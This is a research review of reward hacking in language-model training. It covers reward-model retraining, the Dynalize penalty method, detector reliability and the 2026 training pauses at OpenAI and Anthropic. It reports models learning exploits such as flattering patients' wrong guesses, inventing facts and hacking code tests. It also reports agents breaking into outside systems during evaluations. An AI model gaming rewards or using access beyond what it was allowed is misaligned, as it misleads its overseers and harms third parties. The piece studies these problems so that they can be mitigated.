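- **From the last trained model.** The model overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- **From a blend of weights.** The researchers mixed the last trained model with the model from which its round had started. This improved steadily on average but could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimized most.

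Wolf and colleagues link the model's failure to recover with falling entropy, meaning its answers became less varied during long training. Once a model has nearly stopped producing good answers, a better reward model has few of them to reinforce.

However, the continued runs started from the model at the end of each round, after it had already overoptimized. A developer who stops in time would resume from a much less overoptimized checkpoint, which the researchers did not test. Their results do suggest keeping the original model and comparing a restart from it with a run resumed from the saved checkpoint. The researchers stress early stopping for methods that don't go back to the original model.

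### Retraining the reward model

Keeping the preference data from every round worked better than using only the newest data or a sample of fixed size. The advantage was clearest at KL distances of 50 to 200 nats. The gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but stayed positive there in the fourth round with all three methods.

Gao and colleagues predicted that fresh comparisons would move the peak further out, and these results agree with the direction of that prediction. But some overoptimization remained after four rounds, so each round still needs its own stopping point.

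New data helps much less if it covers only the exploits already found. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to write a counselor's replies to patients, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. They listed the bad habits that emerged and built about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply scored high on the original reward model and had none of the listed habits, while the rejected reply had at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 original examples.

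Training against the new reward model made scores on a separate benchmark rise and then fall as before, but most of the exploits were different. Accuracy on ordinary test data had only risen from 78.5% to 78.6%, so this check didn't help predict whether the repair would hold.

The two studies may have found different effects of retraining because their labels came from different sources. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the gold model labeled every new pair, so the labels could correct errors that nobody had identified. Baldo and colleagues derived their labels from a list of known habits and the old reward model's scores, so unlisted errors could survive. Wolf and colleagues also started with much less data, which left more room for improvement. A developer who retrains a reward model should therefore get independent judgments of the latest responses, including ones that look normal.

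### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' main method, Dynalize, looks for new exploits while training continues. It works like this:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that seem to earn reward.
2. It writes at most one new penalty, such as "the reply asks two or more distinct questions". A habit has to appear in responses to at least two prompts.
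3. A smaller model checks every training response against the active penalties.
4. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

If $h_j$ is 1 when a response triggers penalty $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5\sum_j h_j ,$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The researchers trained for 200 steps with 512 responses each, on counseling and on creative writing. Separate benchmarks served as the gold evaluations, with scores from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for writing.

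| Training reward | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize did better than early stopping alone, because even its final models beat the best checkpoints from ordinary training. Its performance still declined somewhat after peaking, so it was worth choosing a checkpoint.

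The patterns that Dynalize suppressed were often harmless in a single response. Under ordinary training, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". By the end, more than 90% of the counseling replies showed at least one of the habits on Dynalize's list, and the average was over four per reply, compared with below two with Dynalize.

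The method can only penalize an exploit that already appears in the responses. "Okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty covered it, and new penalties kept appearing in the counseling run until step 187. An exploit that takes over in 20 steps would leave time for only about four checks.

The evidence is also limited because the counseling comparison rests on one run of each kind. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, so its scores may have favored answers without the habits its penalties targeted. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counseling with two other judges, which gave Dynalize a similar or larger lead at the end of training.

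### How reliable penalties are

A penalty works only if hacking earns less reward on average than an honest attempt, even when the detector makes mistakes. The Qwen3-4B coding experiments give 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, and each response it flags loses 3 points. A hack then earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages about 1.25, including the points lost to wrongful penalties.

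On a problem that the model can't solve, however, an honest attempt averages only 0.2 points. Hacking still earns a higher reward there, and because GRPO compares responses to the same problem, the model still has an incentive to hack. A larger penalty would remove this incentive but would also penalize a larger share of honest attempts. In the benchmark's setting with the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

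An earlier benchmark from 2025 used a similar coding loophole with three seeds per setting. It compared penalties with **screening**, which leaves detected hacks out of the update. With perfect detection, hacking stayed near 0% with penalties and rose to 0.9% with screening. With imperfect detection, most runs either stayed clean or ended with hacking rates of 40% to 60%. Four screening runs and one penalty run ended above 20%.

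*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* covers a coding task and a medical one, and its findings are fairly encouraging. The best interventions performed as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking, although results varied between runs.

The later benchmark with ten seeds is less encouraging about simple versions. Most coding runs still ended in hacking when the researchers penalized responses flagged by an ordinary detector. Improved set-ups, which also used easier problems, did better on two other tasks:

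- On medical questions, the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses. Both kinds of detector cut this by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without the flaw.
- On short biographies, it had learned to invent facts. A language model acting as judge cut this by 86 points, but a detector based on the model's internal activations cut it by only 9.

No method in that benchmark fully prevented hacking without reducing performance. Runs can vary so much that one clean run is weak evidence that a penalty works. If three out of three runs are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 63%. If ten out of ten are clean, it is 26%.

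### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, two large developers paused reinforcement learning for safety and security reasons and changed their training set-ups before resuming. Neither paused because a gold score had peaked, so these cases are not tests of early stopping.

OpenAI's pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to a statement quoted by Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused because it had determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's internal policy required a pause at that level.

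OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems, then continued with smaller runs. It held back larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. In its August update, OpenAI reported that many workloads would stay paused until it could move them to environments that met the new security requirements, and that it would move safety and alignment work first.

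Anthropic's pause followed three incidents it disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its pre-release models for several weeks. By September 1, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning.

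Fortune reported in September that both companies identified their training environments as part of the problem. OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools pause the activity automatically.
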